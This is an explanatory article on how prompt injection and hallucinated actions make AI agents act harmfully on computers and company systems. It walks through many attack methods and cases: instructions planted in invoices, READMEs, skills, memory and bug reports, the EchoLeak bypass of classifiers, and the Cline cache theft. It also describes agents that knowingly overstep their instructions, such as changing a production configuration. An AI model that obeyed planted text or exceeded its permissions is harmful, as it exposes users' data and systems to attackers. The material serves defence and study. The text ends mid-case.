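# Prompt injection and hallucinated actions in AI agents that control computers and older software

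## What can an AI agent do on a computer, and what are the two risks?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can rename files, run commands, change settings, query a database or post an entry in an accounting system. It can do many of these in a row with nobody watching each step.

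Two faults can make that ability harmful. In a prompt injection, somebody writes text that redirects the agent. In a hallucinated action, the model makes something up on its own, such as a file name or the success of an earlier step, and the agent acts on it. When a chatbot makes something up, it produces a wrong sentence that the reader may catch, but an agent that makes the same error can delete a folder.

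### The agent loop

Suppose an office worker has a folder of forty scanned invoices with names like scan0017.pdf, and asks an agent to rename each one by date and supplier. The program around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives before choosing its next step. At the start, the context contains the developer's standing instructions, the worker's request, and a description of each available tool and its arguments.

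The model has no direct access to the disk. It can only produce output, which may include a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding program to do something. The first tool call here would probably be to list the folder. The program gets the list from the operating system, adds the forty file names to the context and runs the model again. The model then outputs a call to read scan0017.pdf, and the program adds the file's text to the context. The model finds a date and a supplier in the text and outputs a call to rename the file. The operating system either renames it or returns an error, and the program adds the outcome to the context before the model moves on to the next file.

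That comes to 81 tool calls if the model handles the files one at a time (one listing, forty reads and forty renames). The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message, such as "done", with no tool call attached. The agent may instead write a small script that renames all forty files in a single tool call. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), agents often generate complex new code for each prompt, and that code can read, act and chain several operations together.

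By the end of the job, the context holds one sentence from the worker and forty documents that other companies wrote. It also holds the model's only record of what is in the folder. If a rename fails and the model misses the error message, that record will be wrong, and no separate step in the loop checks it against the disk.

### Three routes into a system, and whose permissions they use

The broadest route is for the agent's program to send text commands to the shell, the program that runs them (usually PowerShell on Windows). According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, a program normally inherits the rights of the account that started it, so a PowerShell or Python process that an agent launches can use whatever that account can reach, unless some other control prevents it. If the worker starts the agent from an ordinary desktop session, the process has the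 worker's own rights, which cover the invoices and everything else the worker can open. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a set-up of this kind for AI-assisted coding, in which the agent runs in the user's session and developers can put containers and filters around its tool calls.

An application programming interface (API) gives an agent narrower access. It is a set of operations that one piece of software offers to others, each with a name and defined arguments, and the agent can request only those operations. Many agents now reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server. Microsoft calls the MCP servers in Windows "agent connectors". Its two examples are a File Explorer connector, which lets agents organise and retrieve local files with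 the user's consent, and a System Settings connector, which lets them change settings such as dark mode.

The agent's permissions on this route depend on how the connection is configured. The MCP server may pass along the worker's own login, and the database then applies the worker's rights. Or the server may use a service account, which is a login for a program rather than a person. Companies often share one service account among several programs and give it broad rights. An agent using such an account can change records that the worker who gave it the task could not, and the database log will show the service account's name for every change.

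The remaining way for an agent to control software is through the screen. The program sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns a click at some position or a string to type. The program performs that action and takes another screenshot. An agent that works this way is called a computer-use agent. It can operate any application with a window, including software that has never had an API. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, the company's agent for Windows, as using vision to "click, type and scroll like a human would". Microsoft began rolling it out to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows, on 17 November 2025, according to the company's *Copilot on Windows* (2025).

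An agent's click has the permissions of whatever login is active. The Windows account that owns the session can be active at the same time as a separate login inside the application, such as a clerk's user name in the accounting program. Copilot Actions has its own Windows account with a separate desktop, and Microsoft compares giving that account access to files with sharing them with family members or coworkers on the same device. The account has fewer rights than the worker's, but still more than renaming invoices requires, because Windows can give it read and write access to folders including Documents, Desktop and Downloads. Microsoft's principles for Windows agents include least privilege, the rule that a user or program should get only the permissions its task needs. For this job, that would mean permission only to read and rename files in a single folder.

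### Two causes, one command

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. This often adds little risk on the user's own computer, since they could do the same damage by hand, but it matters a good deal when the agent has a service account with more permissions than the user has.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email, a shared document or a label in an application's window. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. In the invoice job, one supplier's PDF might contain a sentence instructing AI systems to send the rest of the folder to an outside address. The worker has no reason to open that file, because reading the invoices was the agent's job. If the model treats the sentence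 as part of the task and the agent has a tool for sending mail, the files leave the company without the attacker needing a password. Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" when someone with less authority induces it to misuse its own.

A hallucinated action is based on something the model made up, such as a file, an identifier, the state of a system or the success of an earlier step, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, if one scan in the folder is too faint to read, the model might make up a plausible supplier name, which the agent then uses to rename the file. That error is a nuisance, but the harm could be worse if the worker also asked for a backup. If the copy fails and the model continues as though it had succeeded, the next tool call could delete the originals.

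Prompt injection comes from an outside author, while a hallucinated action comes from the model's own error. Plain bad data is neither. If a supplier prints the wrong date by mistake and the agent copies it into the file name, nobody steered the agent and the model invented nothing. The system that receives the agent's request can't tell what caused it. Suppose the agent deletes scan0017.pdf. The worker may have asked it to clear out duplicates, a hostile invoice may have contained an instruction to delete the file, or the model may have imagined a duplicate. In each case the operating system receives an account, a file and a request to delete, and checks whether that account may delete that file. The request has no field for the reason. A database that receives a deletion statement can't tell the reason either, nor can an accounting program that receives a mouse click.

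Better record-keeping solves part of this problem. Microsoft has introduced an agent ID, separate from the user's ID, so that administrators can audit an agent's actions and tell whether the agent or the user deleted a file. To find out whether the agent was following a planted instruction or its own hallucination, an investigator would also need the model's context from that moment, which the program around the model may not have kept.

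The difference in cause matters most when choosing protections. A filter that searches documents for hostile instructions won't catch a supplier name the model made up, and a model that makes up less may still follow a planted instruction. Withholding the agent's permission to delete protects against both faults, because it blocks the command regardless of its source.

How much that helps depends on the system the agent is controlling. Many organisations still run legacy systems, which are software or hardware that the maker no longer supports, that the owner cannot easily update, or that cannot meet current security requirements. For example, if an old accounting program has one login for the whole office, an administrator cannot remove the agent's access to the delete function without removing everyone else's.

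An agent can also knowingly exceed its instructions. This failure looks similar from outside, because the computer still receives an ordinary command, but it has a different explanation. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of a tool for confining agents, describes a related case. A coding agent updating a website can read the production server's configuration but should not change it. The agent "may decide" that changing the configuration is the fastest way to finish, and so break the live site. Nobody planted any text, and the model may have every fact about the server right. If it also has the restriction in its context and makes the change anyway, the problem lies in what the model is pursuing, which is a separate research subject.

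### Microsoft's warning about its own agents

Microsoft named hallucination and cross-prompt injection side by side on 16 October 2025, the day it announced that Copilot Actions would work on local files. In *Securing AI agents on Windows*, Microsoft wrote that AI models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs". The next sentence turns to malicious content in documents or on-screen elements, which "can override agent instructions, leading to unintended actions like data exfiltration or malware installation". (Exfiltration means copying data out to someone who has no right to it.)

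The same two sentences later appeared on the support page for the feature, Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). An earlier version of the page had described the agent's workspace without a warning. Microsoft has since softened the advice that followed the warning. It's FOSS, a technology news site, quoted Microsoft as recommending "that you only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". By 29 April 2026, Microsoft was asking users to read the information and understand the implications, without the "only". The description of the hazards was unchanged on that date and on 26 June 2026.

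The Windows 11 setting for AI agents has no AI in it. Microsoft explains that the setting creates the separate account and the contained workspace, and that the risk comes from the agent that works there and from what the agent reads. Some press coverage wrongly attributed the risk to the setting itself. The headline of BGR's *Microsoft Issues Warning To Windows 11 Users*, for example, said that the AI feature "can install viruses". The setting is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for every user of the machine.

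The warning shows that the maker of a major operating system regards both faults as present in a product it was giving to testers. It gives no rate for either one, and companies have legal reasons to warn about things that seldom happen. It lists concrete harms from injection but describes hallucination only as a "functional limitation" that leads to unexpected *outputs*. Those two sentences don't mention that a hallucination could overwrite a document, which is an odd omission for an agent that can have write access to the Documents folder. HotHardware's *Microsoft Warns Windows 11 AI Agents May Hallucinate Or Even Install Malware* did include the risk of wrong actions, adding that the agents might "run the wrong commands".

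The feature was still in preview and off by default in late June 2026. The clearest change since then is in containment. Microsoft Execution Containers became generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026, after a preview that Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* dates to June. Millward (2026) also reported the release in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*. Developers and administrators set which files and network addresses an agent may use, and the limits apply whatever the model decides. Microsoft's stated reason is that an agent "cannot be its own security authority", which is true of both hijacked and mistaken agents.

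The status of Microsoft's own Windows agent is less clear. In *Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* (2026), which accompanied the October release, Microsoft still wrote that, with the user's permission, Copilot "will be able to" draw on what is on the PC and take action there.

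## How does text an agent reads become a command it carries out?

When the office worker's agent reads an invoice, the supplier's text goes into the same context as the worker's request. A language model processes that context as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The program around the model inserts markers that label which text is the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), which is the user's message and which is the result of a tool call. These markers are also tokens and influence the prediction as other text does, but no separate mechanism stops a sentence in the invoice from having the same effect as a sentence from the worker.

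Developers train models to give the system prompt and the user priority over anything in a tool result, and models often ignore planted instructions (a later section covers how often they fail). But this training is less reliable than a rule enforced by the operating system. If an administrator makes a file read-only for an account, the operating system blocks every attempt by that account to write to it. A model trained to distrust tool results will probably ignore an instruction in one, but how probable that is depends on how the instruction is worded.

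### What models do with the labels

An agent can treat text as a command even when no attacker is involved. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up the model Phi-3-medium as an email client, told it never to act on requests in the emails, and asked it for a summary. In one email about a team-building event, the sender asked the human recipient to reply to confirm receipt, but the model called the function for sending mail.

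To measure the weakness, they defined a separation score. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short, unrelated instruction. Write *g*(*s*, *d*) for the range of outputs a model *g* produces when it receives *s* as its instruction and *d* as its data. The score is then

$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\;x+d),\;g(s+x,\;d)\big)$$

where D measures how much two sets of outputs differ and E is the average over many examples. A model that merely joined its two inputs together would behave the same way wherever the probe stood, so it would score zero.

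In practice nobody can compute that average exactly, so Zverev and colleagues used probes with a recognisable answer. In one example the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. Of the probes a model answers when they are given as instructions, the score is the share it ignores when they appear in the data. A model that answered 1,000 probes as instructions, and 400 of those again as data, would score 0.6. On a set of 9,160 examples, no model they tested came close to full separation. Rewording the prompt or training the model further either helped little or made the model less useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the definition is still a good description of the missing separation between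 instructions and data.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why the labels fail. The researchers probed models' internal states to find out whom the models represent as the speaker. The represented speaker depended more on the text's style than on its label, so a command in a web page that sounds like a user registers as a user's, even inside a tool result. One technique, planting fabricated reasoning written in the style of the model's own, succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with a near-zero baseline. The degree of confusion inside the model predicted success before the model produced any output. Models do distinguish between speakers to some extent, but largely by style, which the attacker controls.

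### One invoice, step by step

Suppose the worker now asks the agent to enter the month's invoices in the accounting system. Using the worker's login, the agent can read files, edit supplier records and enter invoices for payment. In one PDF, someone has written a sentence to AI systems in small, pale type, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and its record needs a new account number.

The agent's program first extracts the text of the PDF. A conventional invoice program would do the same, but it would keep only the fields its developer had defined, such as the date, the total and the invoice number, and check that the date is a date and the total is a number. The agent's program keeps all the text, because the agent is meant to handle layouts that nobody planned for.

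The text then enters the context. A conventional program would store it in variables, separate from its code, and check each value's type and length before using it. The context has no such separation, and the program has no list of acceptable values to check prose against.

Next, the model chooses an action. In conventional software, the developer fixes the possible operations in advance. An unusual total might send an invoice to manual review, but it couldn't make the program edit supplier records if the program has no step for that. An agent chooses its operations as it runs, so if the model treats the planted sentence as part of its task, its next output is a tool call to edit the supplier's record.

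The program around the model receives that call and checks that the tool exists and the arguments have the right form. A conventional accounting system might accept new bank details only through a separate form, with a second employee's approval. The agent's tool lacks that safeguard unless its developer added it.

Last, the database checks the login and accepts the change, because the worker is allowed to edit supplier records. The same check was usually enough for a conventional program, because fixed code limited what the login would request. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) describe the general fault, in which an agent's permissions stay the same while the trustworthiness of its requests changes with what it has just read. In their example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

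The agent then enters the other invoices and correctly reports that the job is done. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack "task preserving". The worker has no failed task to look into, and the next payment to that supplier goes to the attacker.

A fraudster can deceive a clerk or a conventional program by printing a false account number in the usual place on an invoice. Prompt injection also lets the fraudster request operations that were never part of the job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example of how an agent might exceed its job even without an attacker. A subscription that invoice processing depends on is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because renewal falls outside its rules, and this rigidity protects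 the company. An agent may infer that renewing helps the task and try to pay.

### Where the text can come from

Prompt injection had a name by 2022, but most people still pictured a user typing the attack into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attack is placed in text the model reads from another source. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They compared processing untrusted text to running arbitrary code, and noted that an attacker may only need to state a goal because the model can work out the steps.

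Greshake and colleagues mainly injected prompts through web pages. Bing Chat, running in a sidebar of the Edge browser, could read whatever page the user had open, and text the user couldn't see still affected the model. Email is even easier for an attacker to use, since anyone who knows an address can write to it. Greshake and colleagues foresaw messages that would spread like a worm, with each hijacked assistant emailing the instruction to new victims.

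Support tickets and bug reports carry the same risk, because strangers write them and the agent's job is to act on them. Chang and colleagues describe an attack through the MCP server of GitHub, a site where developers keep code. The attacker files a plausible bug report on a public project, and a developer asks an agent to handle it. The agent then collects information from the developer's private projects and publishes it in a proposed change to the public one. A web server's log also contains text sent by visitors, including attackers, even though it looks more like internal data.

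An instruction planted in a spreadsheet can do harm without a tool call, so a filter that checks only tool calls would miss it. In another of their cases, an instruction in one cell made a command-line model print data from other rows inside a special character sequence. The Mac's Terminal program interpreted the sequence and sent the data out in a network lookup.

An agent has tool descriptions in its context before it opens any document. Whoever controls an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools and can plant instructions in them, a technique that Shi and colleagues call tool poisoning. "Skills", files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, have the same weakness. Chang and colleagues describe how an attacker could take a genuine skill on security practices, add instructions in invisible characters, and make Anthropic's Claude run a command the attacker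 chose. A rule to distrust outside content would not cover the skill, because the user installed it deliberately.

Computer-use agents read screenshots, so any text on screen could carry an injected instruction, including text in an image, a notification or a file name. They also open documents. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Claude to follow the set-up instructions in a PDF. Claude refused a plainly destructive command in the PDF, but it decoded and ran a disguised version.

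An injection can outlast the task if the agent stores it in memory. Some agents keep notes about the user or about working rules and load them at the start of later sessions. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that planted an instruction in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested and asked whether the summary had been useful. Answering either yes or no triggered the instruction, and Copilot saved a malicious rule that affected later conversations and would have remained even if the document had been deleted.

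*Bad Memory* (2026) found, in tests of two agent systems with four models, that a model could refuse a malicious instruction but still leave it in the memory file, where a later session or a weaker model might obey it. Attack success rates varied widely between models. Some agents cleaned up their own memory files, while others moved the risky text to a more trusted place. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tracks exposure to harmful text, its storage and its later use as separate outcomes.

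### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs send commands to most business databases in a language called SQL. If a program pastes whatever a visitor types in a web form's surname field straight into an SQL command, the visitor can type characters that end the surname and begin a second command, which the database will run. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database never interprets the surname as a command, even if it contains SQL.

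Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, still holds that the two have the same underlying problem, the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against the comparison. David C worries that engineers who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix.

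He argues that parameterised queries work because they enforce a distinction databases already make between instructions and data. A language model only predicts the next token. Filters, training that favours instructions over data, and markers around untrusted text all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, so organisations should reduce its likelihood and limit its effects. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

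One reply comes from the history of hardware. Zverev and colleagues note that processors can mark regions of memory as not executable, and that all the major operating systems adopted such protections more than twenty years ago. Ordinary memory holds both code and data as bits, so the lack of a built-in distinction doesn't prove that nobody can add one. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to add one to the architecture of a language model, and uses the separation score to test the result. I think this is a real reply to "never", but not yet to the practical warning. A processor checks the mark on every instruction, while a high separation score is an average over test examples, and an attacker can search for the exceptions.

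Users also don't always want instructions and data kept separate. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. The agent should ignore that line if the user asked for a summary, but follow it if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A programmer writing an SQL query knows beforehand that a surname is never a command, but the developer of a general agent can't know that about the text in a document. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would need some way to decide when a user has delegated authority to a text, and how much.

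Shi and colleagues make the broader claim that no procedure can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions on every input. They derive this from the halting problem, the proof that no program can predict for every other program whether it will finish. The argument may be right about perfect prediction, but it matters less in practice than it sounds, because a database can refuse a particular deletion when the request arrives without predicting the agent's behaviour. David C similarly recommends putting fixed safeguards outside the model and lowering the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

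### How far the confused deputy fits

David C prefers an older comparison, from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It describes an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write there, and the billing information was lost.

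The compiler had not been compromised, but it had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have given it one for the billing file without already having that capability.

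The invoice agent has the same main weakness as the compiler. It acts with the worker's authority on text from a supplier who has none, and the database checks only the agent's login. For this reason, Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a company that sells security tools, proposes capabilities for agents. These would help whenever the planted instruction needs a power that the task does not. For example, an agent whose capabilities let it only read forty PDFs and add forty entries could not edit a supplier's record.

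Capabilities limit what a confused agent can do without making it harder to confuse, so they help less when the task requires the power that could be misused. Hardy's compiler could distinguish its statistics file from the user's output file, and only lacked a way to specify which was which. A model can be wrong about whose request it is serving, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable". If the worker asks the agent to pay invoices, the agent must have the capability to pay, and, as Chang and colleagues observe, an expected payment can still go to the wrong account.

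### Two tests of exposure

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for one kind of harm, data theft. An agent is exposed if it can access private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. The third condition is easy to overlook because even loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click can send data out. GitHub's MCP server met all three conditions in a single tool.

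Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The important change from the trifecta is the phrase "change state", which means to alter something in the system, such as by editing a record or deleting a file.

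The invoice-renaming agent described at the start shows why that matters. It reads suppliers' PDFs in a folder of private documents and must be able to alter files. The results for three versions of it are below.

| Version of the agent | Can send data out | Can change files | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a mail tool | Yes | Yes | Exposed | Exposed |
| No mail tool or network | No | Yes | Not exposed | Exposed |
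| No network, read-only | No | No | Not exposed | Within the rule |

In the middle version, a planted sentence could make the agent delete every invoice in the folder. No data would leave the company, but the loss could be worse than a leak. Hardy's billing file was a loss of this kind too. Willison defined the trifecta around stolen data, so it doesn't cover such losses and is a poor test for an agent whose whole job is to change things. The read-only version passes both tests, but it can only suggest new names, which the worker then has to apply.

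The Rule of Two also has gaps. Meta states that it does not cover hallucinations or an agent's mistakes, and a read-write agent that sees only trusted files can still delete the wrong one. Removing [A] also depends on knowing which sources to trust, and the doctored skill came from a source the user had accepted. Stored memory creates another gap because the rule applies within a session, and the count of properties restarts with each new one. An agent could read a hostile document on Monday with no power to change anything, save an instruction from it, and load that instruction on Tuesday with full access to the accounts.

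## What have hijacked agents done to computers and company systems?

Most published cases of hijacked agents are demonstrations, in which researchers write hostile text and give it to an agent on a machine or account they control to show what an attacker could do. In a real attack, someone plants the text where it will reach people who never agreed to a test.

Reports often don't clearly distinguish demonstrations from actual harm. For example, *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, concerns a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security researchers. They showed that a clean-looking code repository could make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give an outsider remote access to a developer's machine. The monitor lists it for "direct harm to developers through potential unauthorized access", but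 potential access hasn't harmed anyone yet.

### Files and credentials

A developer's computer usually holds source code and the keys to other systems, so a coding agent is a good target. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes an attack named ContextCrush, from a white paper by the security vendor Noma. The attacker hides instructions in a software library's documentation. When a developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, for help, the agent fetches the documentation and follows the instructions, reading local files with the developer's permissions and posting their contents on a GitHub page that the attacker controls. The developer sees ordinary coding help and nothing on the machine changes, but the attacker now has source code or passwords. The article presents ContextCrush as a real incident, although it was a researchers'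 demonstration.

Browsers with a built-in agent can expose passwords too. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* (2026) reports that the security firm LayerX demonstrated an attack in which planted text sets up a fictional game. The model then treats a risky action in the real browser as a move in the game.

In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an undisclosed instruction to his own project telling coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. This put the tool's users at risk, because their agents would have deleted the files with the users' own permissions. According to the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

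### Code execution on the machine

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack that uses an instruction designed to look unremarkable, unlike the blunt jqwik instruction. The attack targets coding agents when they check other people's code for security flaws, a use that both Anthropic and OpenAI advertise.

The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files. In the README, the project's documentation file, a note recommended running a script as a routine security check. The script referred to well-known checking tools, but it also launched a hidden program that stood in for an attacker's. The researchers put the source code of a harmless program next to the hidden one, with enough text in common that the two would appear linked on inspection.

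They then asked Claude Code and, separately, OpenAI's Codex to test the folder for security problems. The agents read the documentation, inspected the script, judged it safe and ran it, which started the hidden program on the user's machine. An attacker's program would have had the same access as the agent's process. Milanov and Khlaaf did not try to gain further rights or reach other computers.

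Both agents were running in an optional mode in which a classifier approves commands it rates as safe and asks the user only about the rest. The researchers had written the text for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in some runs the newer models detected that the program didn't match its supposed source and ran it anyway. This proof of concept shows that the attack can work but gives little indication of how often it would.

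The README contained a recommendation, not an order, and a human contributor might well have followed it and been caught the same way. But the agent was supposed to check whether the code was dangerous, and it took advice on how to do that from the code's own documentation.

The AI Now Institute advises against using any agent on untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, and argues that better models won't remove the problem. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, agrees that better models won't remove it, but disagrees with abandoning agents for defence. He blames a set-up in which a single process handles untrusted data, can run commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a guard.

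The experiment supports his narrower claim better, because the command ran without a sandbox. Milanov and Khlaaf answer that sandboxes have flaws too, and cite two in Claude Code's, but they did not attempt an escape themselves. They point out that once an attacker's code is running, the attacker no longer needs the agent and can go after access keys directly. Their example is "Agentjacking", an attack in which the security firm Tenet planted a fake bug report in the error-tracking service Sentry. The attack worked 85% of the time on agents including Claude Code and Cursor, according to The Hacker News.

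Milanov and Khlaaf reported the finding to Anthropic and OpenAI, although it falls outside both companies' disclosure policies. Neither The Hacker News nor Infosecurity Magazine quotes a reply from either company.

Some earlier demonstrations also exploited automatic approval. In 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red showed that planted text could make two Amazon coding tools, Amazon Q Developer and Kiro, run code on a developer's machine. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that the attack needed an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file, but acknowledged that the tools could run certain common commands, such as those for searching files, without asking anyone. Cursor had a related flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), an attacker could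 tamper with the agent's environment so that a command on its pre-approved list ran something else. The list made the attack easier because Cursor automatically approved the commands the attacker needed.

Attackers can put hostile text where people are unlikely to look. In DockerDash, another demonstration in Noma's white paper, the text is in the descriptive data attached to a Docker image, a packaged piece of software. When the developer's AI assistant inspects the image, the assistant runs the attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

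### Company documents and mail

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the company's mail and documents and putting what it finds into the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this by sending a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak.

The email contained instructions for the model. If Copilot's search retrieved the email, those instructions would enter the model's context alongside company material that Copilot had retrieved with the employee's access. The model could then copy some of that material into a web address on the attacker's server. In the older form of this attack, Willison explains, the user has to click a link, whereas an image can load automatically. EchoLeak required no action by the victim, so researchers call it a "zero-click" attack.

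*EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past several of Copilot's protections in a row, including Microsoft's classifier for cross-prompt injection and its removal of suspicious links. Each of these checked text for signs of an attack, and Aim Labs found wording and formatting that avoided them.

Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that customers did not need to take any action and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft says that no bad actor obtained user data, according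 to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle. The term is accurate in that Aim Labs attacked a product on sale rather than a laboratory model, but it doesn't mean that a company lost any documents.

A public web form can serve as well as an email. In ForcedLeak, also from Noma's white paper, the attacker fills in the form through which a company collects sales enquiries, and the entry becomes a record in Salesforce, a system for managing customers. An employee later asks Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry. The agent treats the planted text as authoritative, looks up sensitive customer records and sends them out in the address of an image. Salesforce restricts which domains such images may come from, but the attacker's address was on a domain that the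 list still allowed. This was a demonstration as well, and it shows how text from a stranger can gain credibility by being stored in the company's own database. (A later section covers attacks through database connectors and ServiceNow.)

An attacker can sometimes take over an agent without planting any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Manifold Security demonstrated this on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent offers nine built-in tasks that start with a click, but it didn't check that a person had clicked. Another extension in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. A filter for hostile instructions wouldn't catch this attack, because Anthropic wrote the instructions that Claude followed.

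### Software distributed to others

In the two best-documented intrusions involving planted prompts, intruders altered software products, and users installed the altered versions as updates. Neither intrusion did much damage, for different reasons.

The first involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the project's automated build system held an access token with more rights than it needed. An intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process included that code in version 1.84.0. Someone claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media that he had submitted a proposed change on 13 July 2025 and received "admin credentials on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension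 for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The altered version came out on 17 July.

AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) describes malicious code added to Amazon Q that included a prompt telling the agent to delete local files and then the user's cloud resources, including stored data, virtual servers and user accounts. The agent would have used the developer's own access to the computer and to Amazon's cloud. The code never ran because it contained a syntax error. AWS said the code had changed nothing in any customer's systems. The company replaced the credentials and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

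SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension since its launch, but this total doesn't tell us how many people received the altered version. The intruder got the prompt into the product by a conventional method, using an over-privileged token, and the prompt would then have done the damage.

The attack on Cline, another AI coding assistant, came through a prompt. Its developers had set up an agent to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, starts on 21 December 2025, when Cline gave this agent, a version of Claude Code, the ability to run shell commands and let any GitHub user trigger it by filing a report. Rizwan writes that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

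The agent could read Cline's GitHub repository and write to bug reports, but it couldn't change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who could run commands through the agent could push the genuine files out of the cache and replace them with altered ones. The nightly job, which had access to the tokens for publishing Cline, would then load the altered files.

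The security researcher Adnan Khan found this flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not respond. While he waited, Khan tested the attack on a public copy of the project, where someone else seems to have seen it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used archived GitHub records to reconstruct what followed. On 28 January an unknown user filed a bug report on the real Cline project. Its title contained an instruction, copied from Khan's test, telling the agent to install a package. The package ran the attacker's code, and Bargury concludes that the attacker then used the cache to steal the publishing tokens.

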